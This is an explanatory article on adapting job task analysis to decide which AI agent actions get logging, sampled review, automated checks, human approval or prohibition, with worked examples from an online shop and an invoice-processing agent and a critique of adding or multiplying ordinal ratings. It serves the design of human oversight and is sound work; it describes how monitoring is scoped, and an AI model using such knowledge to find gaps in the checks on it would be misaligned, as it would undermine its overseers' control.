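# Using job task analysis to decide which AI agent actions need monitoring

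## What job task analysis is and why it might help with AI agents

Job task analysis is a method from industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work. An analyst lists the tasks that make up a job, and people who know the job rate each task on set scales, such as how often it comes up or how serious a mistake would be. Employers have used these ratings for decades to decide what to teach new staff and what to test applicants on. The same ratings might help decide which of an AI agent's actions need a check, and how strict that check should be.

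An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, which are other programs such as a mail client, a database or a payment service. An action is one step in which the agent reads or changes something outside the model, usually through a tool call (a request from the model to one of those programs). Looking up a customer's order and refunding it are both actions. The text a model produces while working out what to do next is not an action, because it doesn't read or change anything outside the model.

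Agents can take far more actions than people can review. Suppose a small online shop has an agent handle its customer email, and the agent takes ten actions on each of 400 messages a day. A person who spent thirty seconds on each of those 4,000 actions would need 33 hours to review one day's work. At five seconds each, the review would still fill most of a working day, and five seconds is hardly long enough to judge a refund. People who must approve everything also tend to start approving without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. The shop therefore has to choose which actions people will review.

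It has more to choose from than checking or not checking. An action's monitoring level is the scrutiny it gets, and there are five:

| Monitoring level | What happens | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system records the action, and people read the record only if something goes wrong | Looking up an order |
| Sampled review | A person reads a random share of the actions afterwards | Answering a question about delivery times |
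| Automated check | A program or a second model tests the action before it takes effect | Changing the address on an unshipped order |
| Human approval | The agent waits until a person agrees | Refunding more than £100 |
| Prohibition | The agent cannot take the action at all | Deleting customer accounts |

Logging and sampled review catch mistakes after they happen, which is good enough for a badly worded email but of little use once money has left the account.

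The right-hand column looks like common sense, which may be enough for one small shop. A large company might have agents with several hundred kinds of action across billing, hiring and IT, and each department's manager might think their own agents' actions are the delicate ones. Such a company would benefit from a method that different people can apply in the same way and that leaves a written record of the reasons.

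### How the method works

In their chapter on job analysis in the *Handbook of Industrial, Work and Organizational Psychology* (edited by Anderson, Ones and colleagues, 2001), Juan Sanchez and Edward Levine use the term "job analysis" for a family of methods, some of which study the worker's abilities or personality. Job task analysis is the method in that family that works from a list of tasks.

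The analyst first collects information by watching people work, interviewing them, reading their diaries and documents, and sending out questionnaires. The right mix of methods depends on the job. Sanchez and Levine point out that watching a public accountant reveals little, since most of the work is mental. An agent is easier to observe because its tool calls can leave a record.

Next, the analyst turns the material into task statements. A usable statement has a verb, an object, and a purpose or context. For example, a set of sample prompts from SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, treats "handles correspondence" as too vague and "Responds to customer email inquiries within 24 hours" as usable. SIOP drafted much of that document with a language model as a demonstration, so it is a useful illustration but carries little authority. The full list of statements is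 called the task inventory.

Subject-matter experts, people who know the work well enough to judge it, then rate each task in the inventory. They are usually the people who hold the job, but Sanchez and Levine recommend adding others who see a different side of it, such as training specialists to judge how hard a task is to learn. Common scales cover how often workers do the task, how long it takes, how hard it is to learn, and how serious the result would be if someone did it wrongly. The last scale, called consequence of error, is the obvious one to start from when deciding what to monitor. The analyst uses one or more of these ratings to work out each task's criticality, meaning how much attention it deserves overall.

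The next step is to set a cut-off that separates the tasks that count from those that don't. The SIOP prompts, for example, build the essential functions in a job description from tasks that score at least 3.0 for frequency or at least 4.0 for criticality, with no reason given for either number. Job analyses can go wrong at this step. As expert witnesses in hiring disputes, Sanchez and Levine had seen very detailed job analyses with no rules for turning the data into a hiring procedure. They conclude that the rules matter as much as the data.

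Organizations use critical tasks in different ways. A training department spends its teaching hours on them, and a licensing body devotes more of its exam questions to them. In hiring, the outcome of a court case can depend on them. The city of Dallas once required firefighter candidates to climb a six-foot fence within a set time. A larger share of women than men failed, and the court asked the city to show how the fence related to the job. The city presented a job analysis, which found that the average fence in its area was six feet high and that firefighters often had to climb one.

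To write a hiring test, the analyst has to work out from the tasks what knowledge, skills and abilities a person needs. Sanchez and Levine think people without a background in psychology often fail at this step. Monitoring an agent wouldn't require it, because a monitoring level is assigned to the task itself. But the analyst would have to decide how much scrutiny a given rating calls for, and practice in hiring and training offers little direct help with that.

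The chapter's closest example of monitoring comes from the Basque Country, where the government was setting up a new police force among residents who distrusted the police. It surveyed residents about their security needs, then used task analysis to compare the time officers spent on each task with what residents had asked for. The government was using a task list to oversee how a workforce spent its time, but a monitoring scheme for agents has to pick out single actions.

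### Where the method came from

The critical incident technique grew out of the US Army Air Forces' Aviation Psychology Program, which selected and classified aircrew during the Second World War. Flanagan, one of the program's psychologists, turned that experience into a general procedure after the war and named it in *The critical incident technique* (1954). Observers report particular episodes in which someone's behaviour made a clear difference to the outcome, good or bad, and the analyst works out from the reports what the job demands. These incidents need not be emergencies. The technique needs incidents to work from, which is a drawback when the job is new.

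Researchers at the US Air Force later used task inventories instead. They listed the tasks in a specialty, often hundreds of them, and had airmen mark which ones they did and how much of their time each took. These inventories cover dull tasks as well as memorable ones, including tasks that nobody has yet got wrong.

The law then gave American employers a strong reason to do job analyses. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Supreme Court stressed in *Griggs v. Duke Power* and *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* that employers must be able to show that their selection methods relate to the job. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) call for a job analysis that shows the "critical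 or important work behavior(s)" in a job. Sanchez and Levine think this wording is probably why American analysts came to describe jobs task by task.

The Guidelines are now losing their legal standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressed employers into racial discrimination. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed them from the federal hiring rules but kept the requirement that employment practices rest on "sound job analysis". The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The dispute is about liability for unequal hiring outcomes and doesn't change the method of rating tasks.

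The best-known public store of task data is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor set up to replace its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. It covers more than 900 occupations and about 20,000 task statements, according to Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*. It also has broader descriptions of work activities so that users can compare jobs.

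### Applying it to agents

The proposal is to treat an agent's work as a job. An organisation would list the agent's tasks and have people who know the work rate each one, especially for consequence of error. It would then convert the ratings into monitoring levels, using cut-offs it had set in advance. Tasks with the lowest ratings would only be logged, and those with the highest would need human approval or be prohibited. Each action would get the monitoring level of its task.

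Job task analysis requires someone to list the tasks, which is harder than it sounds even for human jobs. Sanchez and Levine observed in 2001 that jobs in many businesses were changing so fast that detailed descriptions soon went out of date. For an agent that can run any command on a computer, there is no obvious limit to the tasks the list would have to include.

The ratings also have to be consistent. If two panels of experts disagree about which of the same tasks are dangerous, the monitoring depends on who was on the panel.

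Most importantly, the ratings have to track real harm, so that the tasks with high scores are the ones where mistakes do damage. Job analysis has a long history but little evidence on this point. Sanchez and Levine note that researchers rarely evaluate a job analysis by its consequences. In a 1980 study that did, Levine and two colleagues gave personnel specialists job descriptions produced by different methods of analysis, and the specialists wrote very similar exams from all of them. A quick sort of an agent's tasks might likewise lead to much the same monitoring as an elaborate one. Nobody appears to have published the study that would settle this, which would rate an agent's full task list and then compare the ratings with the harm that followed. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from human jobs, and some of it may apply poorly to agents.

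One clear advantage of studying agents is that their logs can show how often they do a task and how long it takes. Sanchez and Levine found it paradoxical that analysts still asked experts to estimate these figures for human workers, when call centres and trucks with on-board computers were already recording them. With agents, the experts can focus on what logs cannot show, chiefly how bad a mistake would be.

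Alternatives to job task analysis include capability-based scoping and risk-based scoping. Capability-based scoping means choosing what to evaluate or guard based on what a model can do. If tests show that a model can find security holes in software, for example, its developer puts safeguards around that ability, whatever work the model does. Risk-based scoping means making that choice by working back from possible harms and their likelihood. An analyst might start from a leak of customer data and ask which actions could lead to one.

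### Job analysis in research on AI and work

Economists and computer scientists have produced most of the recent research on AI and work. Putka and colleagues reviewed 19 core studies and complain that this research relies heavily on task lists but takes little from the field that produces them. Sixteen of the studies used O\*NET data, yet the reviewers saw "very little cross-fertilization" with the literature on how analysts have traditionally studied jobs, or with modern research on job performance. Two of the three reviewers work for HumRRO, a research organisation that approaches the subject from industrial-organisational psychology, and the third works for the centre that runs O\*NET, so they have a professional interest in this conclusion.

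However, the report is about AI's effect on jobs, not about monitoring AI. It proposes 16 indices for O\*NET, most of them in pairs. One index in each pair covers automation, defined as AI acting without human approval, and the other covers augmentation, where AI assists a person who stays responsible. An agent that works unsupervised falls under automation. But an automation index measures how far AI could take over a piece of work, so two tasks could get the same score even if a mistake would be trivial in one and disastrous in the other. The report supports applying job analysis to AI in general, but it is not evidence that task ratings can identify which actions need monitoring.

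Putka and colleagues criticise earlier studies for focusing too narrowly on tasks. Doing a job well also includes things like helping colleagues, they argue, and a job may be more than the sum of its tasks. Anyone who wants to monitor agents from a task list has to answer the same criticism. HumRRO presents the recommendations by Putka and colleagues as an addition to the earlier work.

Researchers in several of the reviewed studies matched millions of interactions with Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude to O\*NET's descriptions of work, to find out which tasks people were using the systems for. This is close to what a monitoring scheme would need, and it shows that AI use can be sorted by task on a large scale. Putka and colleagues caution that these chat applications represent a fairly narrow range of what AI can do at work. O\*NET's statements are also limited for monitoring because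 they describe what a human worker does. Matching a conversation to a bookkeeping task shows what the help was for. It doesn't show the actions that someone has to decide whether to check, such as which files an agent opened or which payments it sent.

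## Breaking an agent's work into tasks that can be rated

Even good raters can't rate a badly divided task list well. They couldn't say how serious a mistake in "Manage customer accounts" would be, because the phrase covers everything from fixing a misspelt name to deleting the account. The analyst has to divide the work finely enough that each statement has one sensible rating, but not so finely that the list becomes unmanageably long.

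### Writing a task statement

OPM's *Best Practices in Item Writing* includes the task statement "Sort incoming mail into functional groups for distribution", where the words after the verb and object explain how and why. The California Department of General Services' *Task Statements* also calls for naming the tools or software the worker uses. That detail is useful when the worker is an agent, because a program can intervene when the agent calls a tool.

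The fullest guidance comes from nuclear facilities. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Table-Top Job Analysis* (1994) divides a job into duty areas, and each duty area into tasks. A maintenance mechanic might have pumps as one duty area, with tasks such as installing, repairing and inspecting a pump. The department's companion *Training Program Handbook* (1994) also divides tasks into steps. A small team of experts can usually break down a whole job in two or three days, normally into 8 to 12 duty areas and 50 to 200 tasks.

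A task must have a definite beginning and end, take a short time, and make sense independently of other work. It must also have at least two steps, be observable, and result in a product, service or decision. Using a tool is not a task by itself. When a mechanic uses a screwdriver to adjust a carburettor, the task is adjusting the carburettor.

By these criteria most tool calls are not tasks either. An agent's work has its own levels, which line up only roughly with those of a human job:

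| Agent's level | Example from the online shop | Nearest level in a human job |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Settle a complaint about a damaged item | Several tasks, perhaps from more than one duty area |
| Subgoal | Refund the customer | Task |
| Tool call | Send a request to the payment service | Step |
| Arguments of the call | Order 5127, £38, original card | Details of the step |

The arguments are the details the model fills in when it makes a call. Experts would naturally rate the subgoals, since those are the tasks, but software can only stop a call. Somebody therefore has to link each call to its task, and one type of call can serve several tasks. For example, the shop's agent might send the same type of refund request for a damaged item, a cancelled order or a £5 apology for late delivery. If those tasks have different monitoring levels, the system needs a way to tell which one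 the agent is doing.

### When to stop subdividing

In 1967, Annett and Duncan published a rule for breaking work into tasks. The rule is part of hierarchical task analysis, which researchers developed in the 1960s to train process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. As Annett explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003), the analyst starts from the goals of the work rather than a list of activities, because people can reach the same goal in different ways. This suits agents, which may handle two similar complaints with quite different sequences of tool calls.

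The analyst splits each goal into subgoals. Each piece of work, called an operation, has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the goal has been reached. A plan gives the order of the operations and any conditions, such as "if the policy doesn't cover the item, go straight to the reply". Annett notes that a person or a machine can perform an operation.

An analyst could keep splitting operations indefinitely, so to decide when to stop, they multiply the probability that an operation fails (P) by the cost of failure (C). If the product is acceptably low, the analyst stops. If it is too high, the analyst subdivides the operation to find the source of the trouble. Annett prefers this to a fixed set of levels, such as job, task and subtask, which gives too much detail in some places and too little in others.

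Suppose the shop analyses the assignment "Settle a complaint about a damaged item" and will accept an expected loss of up to 25p each time the agent does an operation. The figures below are invented:

| Operation | P | C | P × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the order | 1% | £5 | 5p | Stop |
| 2. Refund the customer | 2% | £60 | £1.20 | Subdivide |
| 2.1 Check that the policy covers the item | 0.3% | £60 | 18p | Stop |
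| 2.2 Work out the amount | 1.5% | £60 | 90p | Subdivide |
| 2.3 Send the refund | 0.2% | £60 | 12p | Stop |
| 3. Reply to the customer | 2% | £3 | 6p | Stop |

To work out the amount, the agent has to look up the price paid and subtract any earlier refund. Suppose test runs show that it often skips the subtraction. The analyst can then stop breaking the task down, because the source of the error is known and a program can remedy it by blocking any refund that would take the total above the price paid. The subtraction happens inside the model, so it isn't an action and can't be intercepted. The check has to go on operation 2.3, the call that sends the money, even though 2.3 looked safe on its own.

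The example also shows a weakness in the rule. Splitting the refund into three didn't make it any safer, since 18p, 90p and 12p still add up to £1.20. An analyst who split it finely enough could get every piece below 25p. The rule is a good guide to which operations need a closer look, but an operation that falls below 25p only because someone split a larger one should not get lighter monitoring.

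The analyst also has to guess P and C before the experts have rated anything. Annett accepts that estimates may be all the analyst has, but a guess that is too low can leave a danger unnoticed, because the analyst won't break that task down any further. Replying to the customer comes to 6p in the table, which seems right for a clumsy email. But if the agent can attach documents, it could send one customer another customer's invoice, and an analyst who stopped at "reply" would not have listed that risk.

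The method also takes skill. Annett describes a study in which students with some training analysed the task of making a cup of tea or painting a door, and most of them produced poor analyses. Better training helped, though problems remained. In a survey of 30 task analyses from the defence industry, only half specified a stopping rule. According to Stanton's review, also titled *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, ergonomists have nonetheless kept using the method, including to predict errors and to divide work between people and machines. Annett takes this continued use as perhaps the best evidence of the method's value, since researchers rarely report whether the recommendations from their analyses worked. That is fairly weak evidence for using the method to decide which of an agent's actions go unchecked.

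### How fine the tasks should be

Deleting a file is harmless in a scratch folder, where an agent keeps its temporary work, but disastrous in a live database. Any rating has to distinguish these cases, which several recent schemes for AI agents would struggle to do.

The coarsest approach gives the whole agent one rating. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates a hypothetical tool-using agent "Tier 3: High Risk", mainly because it reaches many systems and data could leak from it in many ways. A single rating may help a company decide which agents need a safety review, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which of an agent's actions to monitor.

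Rating each tool is more precise, but still too coarse. *Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns every tool to one of four severity classes, so a file tool would get the same class whether it was used on the scratch folder or the database.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which is about insuring agents, rates categories of action instead. It gives 12 categories a default weight for irreversibility, from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion. Deleting something that can be restored scores 0.70. Writing to a file scores 0.10 if a version-control system keeps the old copies and 0.60 if not. Whoever deploys the agent should override these defaults where backups or approval steps change what can be undone.

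Even a good irreversibility score would overstate the importance of deleting a temporary file from a scratch folder. Without a backup, the deletion is permanent, but it doesn't matter to anyone. The insurance framework accounts for this by weighing other factors afterwards, including how far the damage would spread. A job analyst could instead account for it when wording the task.

At the other extreme, the shop could rate each call with its exact arguments. This would be the most accurate, but a panel can't do it in advance because the call doesn't exist until the agent makes it. An automated check could judge each call as it comes, but such a check is one of the monitoring levels the ratings are meant to assign.

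A workable task statement covers less than a whole tool but more than a single call, and it includes a condition that a program can test. For example, "Delete files" can be split into "Delete files in the agent's own scratch folder" and "Delete records from the live customer database". The two can have different ratings, and a program can tell them apart by reading the location in the call's arguments. Purpose is very useful in statements about human work but less useful here, because a program can check which folder a call names but not why the agent wants to empty it.

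The ultimate stopping rule in Annett's chapter is to break a task down only until the analysis has enough detail for its purpose. For monitoring, that means splitting a task only if the two halves might need different monitoring levels. Refunds of £20 and £30 can share a task statement, but refunds above and below £100 need separate ones if the larger refunds require approval. If a tool call's arguments don't show which case applies, the safe choice is the stricter level. Splitting tasks this way works well for a refund tool with three or four arguments, but badly for a tool that runs any command on a computer, because the argument can be an entire program.

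Dorsey and Oppler, two HumRRO researchers, discuss the same choice in a chapter for the OECD. They are studying what AI can do across occupations rather than how to monitor it, but they also have to decide how specific the items that experts judge should be. Specific items represent a particular job more accurately, while general ones also apply to other jobs and require fewer judgements. Dorsey and Oppler give the example of a typical professional exam with 160 questions. With an exam of that length for each of the roughly 1,000 occupations in O\*NET, experts would have to judge about 160,000 questions. By comparison, O\*NET has only about 2,000 "detailed" work activities and 300 "intermediate" ones, which describe work more broadly.

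An agent's list could grow in the same way. If an analyst split 200 tasks by five conditions each, ten raters using three scales would have to make 30,000 judgements. General statements would keep the list shorter and let a company reuse its billing agent's ratings for its hiring agent, but "Update a record" means something different when the company uses the record to decide who gets an interview.

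Dorsey and Oppler doubt that anyone can settle the right level of detail in advance, because it depends so heavily on what the judgements are for. They propose collecting judgements at several levels and comparing the conclusions. A company could do this with little effort on a sample of its agent's tasks. It can keep a broad statement such as "Change a customer's address" if experts give it the same rating as its narrower versions for shipped and unshipped orders. Otherwise, it needs the narrower statements.

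### From task analysis to a decision about AI

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, went further in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, using a task analysis to decide how to involve people. They wanted a simple way to choose between automation, augmentation and collaboration, in which a person and the AI work back and forth towards a decision.

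The researchers drew 18 criteria from earlier research. Some describe the task, such as how complex, variable and uncertain it is, and whether it relies on unwritten knowledge. Others concern the workers, including their workload, whether they need to keep up their skills, and whether mistakes would have serious consequences. The rest cover the reasons for wanting AI, such as speed or scale. An answer that favoured automation scored 0 points, one that favoured keeping a person involved scored 2, and one that favoured collaboration scored 4. They then weighted the scores and added them up.

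They used applied cognitive task analysis to answer the questions. This is a set of interview techniques that concentrate on the decisions and difficulties in a job rather than its visible steps. They interviewed 4 experts in growing protein crystals, 12 researchers who identify genes and their functions, and 8 curators who were digitising biological collections. The interviews showed the workflow in each area, the hard decisions in it, and the strategies experts used to make them. The crystal growers, for instance, had to choose new experimental conditions without knowing which ones would work.

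Each workflow had three tasks. Photographing specimens scored 16 and was rated suitable for automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30 and were rated suitable for augmentation, and three scored 35 and were rated suitable for collaboration. Two researchers scored each task. About 20% of their scores were direct opposites, which they settled by discussion.

The study shows that a fairly quick set of interviews can produce enough detail to sort tasks, but the interviews are a much less convincing way to decide which tasks need oversight. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews didn't specifically target risk, though they felt that enough information about it came up to score it. They also warn that the method focuses on mentally demanding work and may miss easier tasks. This would be a serious gap for monitoring, because an easy task such as deleting a database can do a lot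 of damage.

Another reason for caution is that a high-stakes task can still score low enough overall to be recommended for automation. The researchers marked all three digitisation tasks as high-stakes, including photographing specimens, the only one of the nine tasks they recommended for automation. High stakes had the joint highest weight, but low scores on the other criteria outweighed it. Irons and colleagues recognise that some factors, such as social or ethical reasons for human control, may need to override the total.

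Irons and colleagues planned to validate the criteria in other fields and were considering adding one on how errors are handled. Later work on agents focuses more on risk. *AURA* (2025) scores each action and its context on several dimensions of risk, then recommends safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Neither relies on interviews like those Irons and colleagues used, so it is still unclear what such interviews would yield if they focused on risk.

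Consultants have also adapted hierarchical task analysis to work that people share with AI. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* gives the example of an operator who checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor who approves the change. When an AI system takes over the routine work, these three steps become seven, four of which involve people reviewing, confirming or watching what the AI does. Listing the steps lets analysts ask how the monitoring itself might fail.

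### Building the list from an agent's logs

A company that already runs an agent can start its task inventory from the agent's logs. An analyst could group a few weeks of tool calls by tool and similar arguments, such as refunds under £100 to the original card. The logs also need to show which assignment each call belonged to, or the analyst won't know what a refund was for. The analyst then writes a task statement for each group, and people who know the work correct the wording and point out groups that combine different tasks.

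Logs have an advantage over written procedures, because people don't always follow procedures. In a project that Human Reliability describes, intensive care nurses sometimes gave urgent drugs without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, and the nurses were uncomfortable telling management about it. A task list based on the rules would have left out this practice. If an agent took a similar shortcut, a log that covered every tool would include it.

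A team of experts listing a job's tasks might forget the rare ones. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the example of a critical task that workers do only once every three years, and suggests checking the finished list against the procedures. For an agent, the analyst should also check the list against the agent's permissions. If the agent can delete customer accounts, deletion belongs on the list even if the agent has never done it. The list will still omit some actions that nobody thought of.

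The first inventory has to exist before a new agent starts work, so there are no logs to build it from. For human jobs, the Department of Energy advises looking first for an existing task list from a similar job and having experts adapt it. The shop could combine such a list with logs from test runs that use made-up customers and no real money.

AURA keeps something close to a running inventory of past actions, with their contexts, scores and safeguards. It can reuse these entries when a similar case comes up, and people can inspect or override them. This saves work, but AURA can reuse an old score after the conditions that justified it have changed.

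Any task inventory goes out of date. The U.S. Department of Energy tells trainers to update their task analyses when procedures, equipment, policies or the job itself changes. An agent's tools and permissions can change in an afternoon. Giving the shop's agent access to the supplier's ordering system would add a duty area, and widening its permissions on an existing tool could make a harmless task dangerous even if the task statement stayed the same.

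A new model is harder to notice, because the tools and the task list may look the same. The goals probably still hold, since customers still want refunds for damaged items. But the new model may reach them by different calls, and it will fail at different rates. In the shop's example, it might remember to subtract earlier refunds but misread the returns policy 1% of the time instead of 0.3%. That would raise operation 2.1's expected loss from 18p to 60p, and the analyst would have to break the operation into smaller steps, which had not been necessary before.

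## Rating each task and combining the ratings into a cut-off

Once the task list is written, a company needs scales for its experts to rate each task on, and a rule for combining the ratings into a decision about whether to monitor it. Such scales and rules exist for human jobs, but most were designed for deciding what to teach, and some work poorly for deciding what to monitor.

Suppose a company has an agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, posts it to the ledger, emails suppliers with questions and releases payments. A few times a week it changes a supplier's stored bank details, and every Friday it files a summary. Most people would guess that changing bank details needs the closest monitoring, since a wrong account number could send a supplier's money to a thief. But several common ways of combining ratings don't rank that task highest.

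### Scales for human jobs

In its training handbook for nuclear facilities, the U.S. Department of Energy has workers rate each task from 1 to 5 on three scales:

| Score | Frequency | Importance (the result of doing the task badly) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once a year | Negligible | Very easy |
| 2 | Every 5 to 12 months | Undesirable: a system or process may become less reliable | Somewhat easy |
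| 3 | Every 3 weeks to 4 months | Serious: may require an Unusual Occurrence Report | Moderately difficult |
| 4 | Every 1 to 2 weeks | Severe: may lead to an Alert Event | Very difficult |
| 5 | More than once a week | Extremely severe: may lead to a serious injury or site emergency | Extremely difficult |

Analysts call the wording beside each number an anchor. The best anchors refer to something the raters can look up. For example, two raters who disagree about whether a mistake would require an Unusual Occurrence Report can check the reporting rules, but they have nothing to check if they disagree about whether a task is "very difficult" or "moderately difficult".

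The department's importance scale actually measures consequence of error, because every anchor describes the result of a badly done task. O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* instead defines importance as how much a task matters to the occupation, from "not important" to "extremely important". Reading invoices could score 5 on that scale because the rest of the job depends on it, even if most misreadings do little harm. Anyone who borrows importance ratings has to find out which meaning the raters used.

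The Department of Energy averages the ratings for each task and puts the averages through a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to one of three answers. "Train" means formal training, "overtrain" means formal training plus regular practice, and "no train" means workers can learn the task on the job. Importance and difficulty normally count for more than frequency. Each facility chooses its own numerical cut-offs, based on how much each scale matters to its operations. Experts and supervisors then review the no-train tasks to make sure none of them needs formal training. A company could copy that last step by having someone read the full list of actions its agent may take unchecked.

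In its handbook on table-top job analysis, the U.S. Department of Energy (1994) has a team of workers sort the tasks by agreement, using a list of criteria for each category instead of scores. A no-train task is easy, done often and rarely done wrong, and mistakes in it do little harm. An overtrain task is critical to safety, needs frequent practice and usually comes up rarely. A "pre-train" task is so rare that workers should learn it just before they do it.

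Doing a task often counts towards training people on it in one handbook's decision tree, but against it in the other's table-top criteria. Both approaches make sense for teaching people, since a lesson on a common task gets more use, but a rare task is easier to forget. Neither is a reason to check an agent's action. For example, a model that changes bank details once a month doesn't get worse at it for lack of practice.

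The US Air Force used scales that come closer to what monitoring needs. *Safety Training Priorities* (Thompson and Ruck, 1984), a study of accidents at work, collected ratings on nine-point scales from supervisors in three specialties. For "consequences of inadequate performance", supervisors judged what would follow from doing a task wrongly, including destroyed material, wasted time, injury and death. For "task delay tolerance", they judged how long a task could wait before the delay had serious consequences, from almost no time for emergency medical aid to a long time for filling out a form. Lower scores on this scale are more serious, so an analyst has to reverse them before combining them with the other ratings.

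Thompson and Ruck also developed a new scale for hazard potential, because some tasks are dangerous even when people do them correctly. Loading a bomb onto an aircraft would be an example. Most of an agent's actions are harmless if they are correct, so rating the consequence of error already captures most of the hazard. The exceptions are actions that are risky even when done correctly, such as running a security test against a live system.

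O\*NET's Consequence of Error item can't be used to rank the tasks in a job, because each occupation gets a single rating. Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a web page that presents the O\*NET data, gives ratings for 894 occupations, with an average of 3.03 out of 5. An accounts clerk's rating would be the same whether the clerk was reading an invoice or changing a supplier's bank details. O\*NET does rate individual tasks for importance, relevance and frequency, but not for consequence of error.

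For this item, workers judge how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that they couldn't easily correct. The Canadian government's definition, in ESDC's *Work Context*, also refers to a mistake that was "not readily correctable". A rater who follows this wording ignores mistakes that are easy to correct. For an agent, it's better to rate consequence and reversibility separately, because a company can often change reversibility. For example, adding a backup makes a deletion reversible without changing the data's value. The word "usually" is also a problem, because the usual mistake with a payment might be a few dollars' difference while the worst empties the account.

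### Which scales suit an agent

Consequence of error suits an agent well, but it needs new anchors. The invoice company could base them on money, with 1 for a loss below $25, 2 for $25 up to $250, and so on in tenfold steps, up to 5 for $25,000 or more. For harms with no obvious price, such as a leak of employees' medical records, the company could follow the Department of Energy and use outside events as anchors, such as a legally required report to a regulator.

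Frequency can also be rated for agents, but the Department of Energy's anchors are too low. On its scale, the invoice agent's weekly summary would score 4 and everything else would score 5, including both the 1,000 invoices it reads each week and the four changes of bank details. A scale for agents has to cover a much wider range of frequencies. The company might give 1 to tasks the agent does fewer than ten times a week and 5 to those it does 500 times or more.

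Delay tolerance needs rewording because a company needs to know how long it has to catch a wrong payment, and rarely how long an agent could put one off. If the bank will recall a payment only on the same day, a review on Friday is too late for Monday's payments. A wrong ledger entry might be easy to correct until the accounts close at the end of the month. Experts could rate each task by the time between the action and when its harm becomes permanent. The company could then tell whether it can review the action afterwards or has to stop it first.

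Difficulty is the scale least likely to carry over to AI agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Definitions of Survey Criteria Scales* (1996) defines a task's difficulty by how much mental activity and motor coordination it takes, but an agent that works through software needs no motor coordination. Thompson and Ruck measured difficulty by how long people need to learn a task. Neither definition gives much reason to expect an agent to struggle with the same tasks as people.

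Difficulty is also a poor guide to the harm a mistake could do, even in human work. In the three specialties Thompson and Ruck studied, the correlations between difficulty and consequences were only 0.27, 0.14 and 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For example, changing a supplier's bank details takes only a few keystrokes, but a mistake could have serious consequences.

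For an agent, the company can replace the difficulty rating with a measured error rate. Trainers rate difficulty partly because they can't watch every worker try every task repeatedly, but the company can run an agent on the same task many times with made-up invoices and count the mistakes. This is a small change to the method, because the table-top criteria already list probability of error separately from difficulty.

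### What experts mean by "important"

Asking the experts a single question, such as "How important is it to monitor this task?", makes it hard to know what they based their answers on, though it would be quicker.

Sanchez and Levine (1989), in *Determining Important Tasks Within Jobs*, studied how people judge the importance of tasks in their own jobs. They had 60 people in four jobs rate their tasks on five dimensions, such as difficulty, and then for overall importance. They used policy capturing, a statistical method for finding which of the separate ratings best account for a person's overall judgement. Importance mainly reflected how critical a task was and how hard it was to learn. Most people combined these two as a weighted sum, in roughly the same way whatever job they held.

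If experts judge an agent's tasks in the same way, they will give extra weight to the ones that are hard for people to learn. An expert might therefore want to monitor the reconciliation of a foreign-currency account, which takes a new clerk months to learn, even if the agent almost never gets it wrong. Experts would also give a lower rating to changing bank details, because anyone can learn that in a minute.

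Sanchez and Levine also found that a score built from the two separate ratings was more reliable than people's direct judgements of importance and agreed more closely with the average rating of overall importance. This supports asking experts about each dimension separately and letting the analyst combine the answers. However, the researchers compared the scores with what workers thought was important, so the result doesn't show that a composite score finds the tasks where mistakes do the most harm. For agents, the analyst should also leave out learning difficulty, which was one of the two ratings in the composite that worked well for people.

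### Adding and multiplying

The simplest ways to combine ratings are to add or multiply them. *Task Analysis* (2021), an article from Los Angeles Pacific University, recommends multiplying frequency, difficulty and criticality to decide what to teach and assess. Its form colours the result blue if the instructor must assess the task, green if they might and red if the task needs no assessment. The author likes having a formula because it lets instructors explain their choices. Engineers multiply ratings similarly in failure mode analysis.

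The invoice company could do the same with frequency and consequence. With the anchors above, its ratings might look like this:

| Task | Frequency | Consequence | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Post a ledger entry | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Email a supplier | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Release a payment | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
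| File the weekly summary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Changing bank details gets the same combined rating as reading an invoice, whether the company adds the ratings or multiplies them. If the company required approval for every task with a product of at least 10, people would check all the payments and ledger entries, but the agent could change bank details unchecked.

Multiplying the ratings goes wrong because they are ordinal, meaning the numbers show only the order of the levels. On the company's scale, a consequence rated 5 is at least 1,000 times worse than one rated 1, since level 1 ends at $25 and level 5 starts at $25,000. But in the product, a frequency rating five times lower cancels out that difference.

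The company can test this by renumbering the levels. Since only their order matters, it could also number the five consequence levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Changing bank details then moves from near the bottom of the list to the top, although the experts' judgments haven't changed. Its product is now 10,000, compared with 4,000 for payments in second place and 50 for ledger entries in third.

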